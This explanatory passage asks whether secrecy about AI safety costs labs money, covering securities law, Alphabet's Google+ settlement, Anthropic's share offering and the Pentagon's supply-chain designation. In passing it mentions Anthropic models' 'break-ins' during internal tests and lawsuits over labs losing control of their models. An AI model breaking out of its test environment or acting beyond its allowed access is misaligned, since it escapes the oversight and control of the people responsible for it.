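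Securities law protects investors, not the public. Under it, a hidden danger matters to a court only if a reasonable investor would have cared about it. If a company hid that its model could help somebody make a weapon, and the news would not have affected the share price, shareholders would have no loss to recover.

### Has lost trust cost any lab money?

The court's ruling on hypothetical risks came from a case against Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind. The case is the best example of secrecy costing an AI lab's owner money. In early 2018 Google found and fixed a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. It told nobody until the *Wall Street Journal* reported the flaw that October. Shareholders sued because Alphabet had continued to describe such problems in its filings as mere possibilities, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay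 $350 million without admitting wrongdoing. A lab that kept quiet about a dangerous model could face the same kind of claim, though this case had nothing to do with AI safety.

Secrecy about AI safety itself has caused no comparable visible loss. Anthropic's offering suggests that neither its exposed code nor its models' break-ins had frightened off many investors. Investors would presumably have paid less if customers had been leaving in large numbers. This evidence is indirect, and the company might have been worth even more with a cleaner record. Law360 mentions a possible valuation of $2 trillion before the offering, but the gap between that and $1.5 trillion could have many causes.

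Customers have less reason than the public to react to secrecy. A business that buys a coding assistant can see for itself whether the assistant works, and a break-in during an internal test usually does not harm the business. Switching to a competitor would not help much if every leading lab withholds similar information.

Anthropic lost the trust of one customer, the Pentagon, by being open about the limits it wanted on military use of Claude, not by hiding anything. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In September an appeals court upheld the designation, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

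Lawsuits and regulation could still be expensive for the labs. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new suits against AI companies over loss of control of their models, and a European fine could reach 3% of a lab's yearly sales. If labs needed approval before releasing a model, each wait would also cost them money. For example, if a new model would earn $50 million a day, a 60-day review would delay $3 billion of revenue. A lab whose records were already open to inspectors might get through the review sooner.
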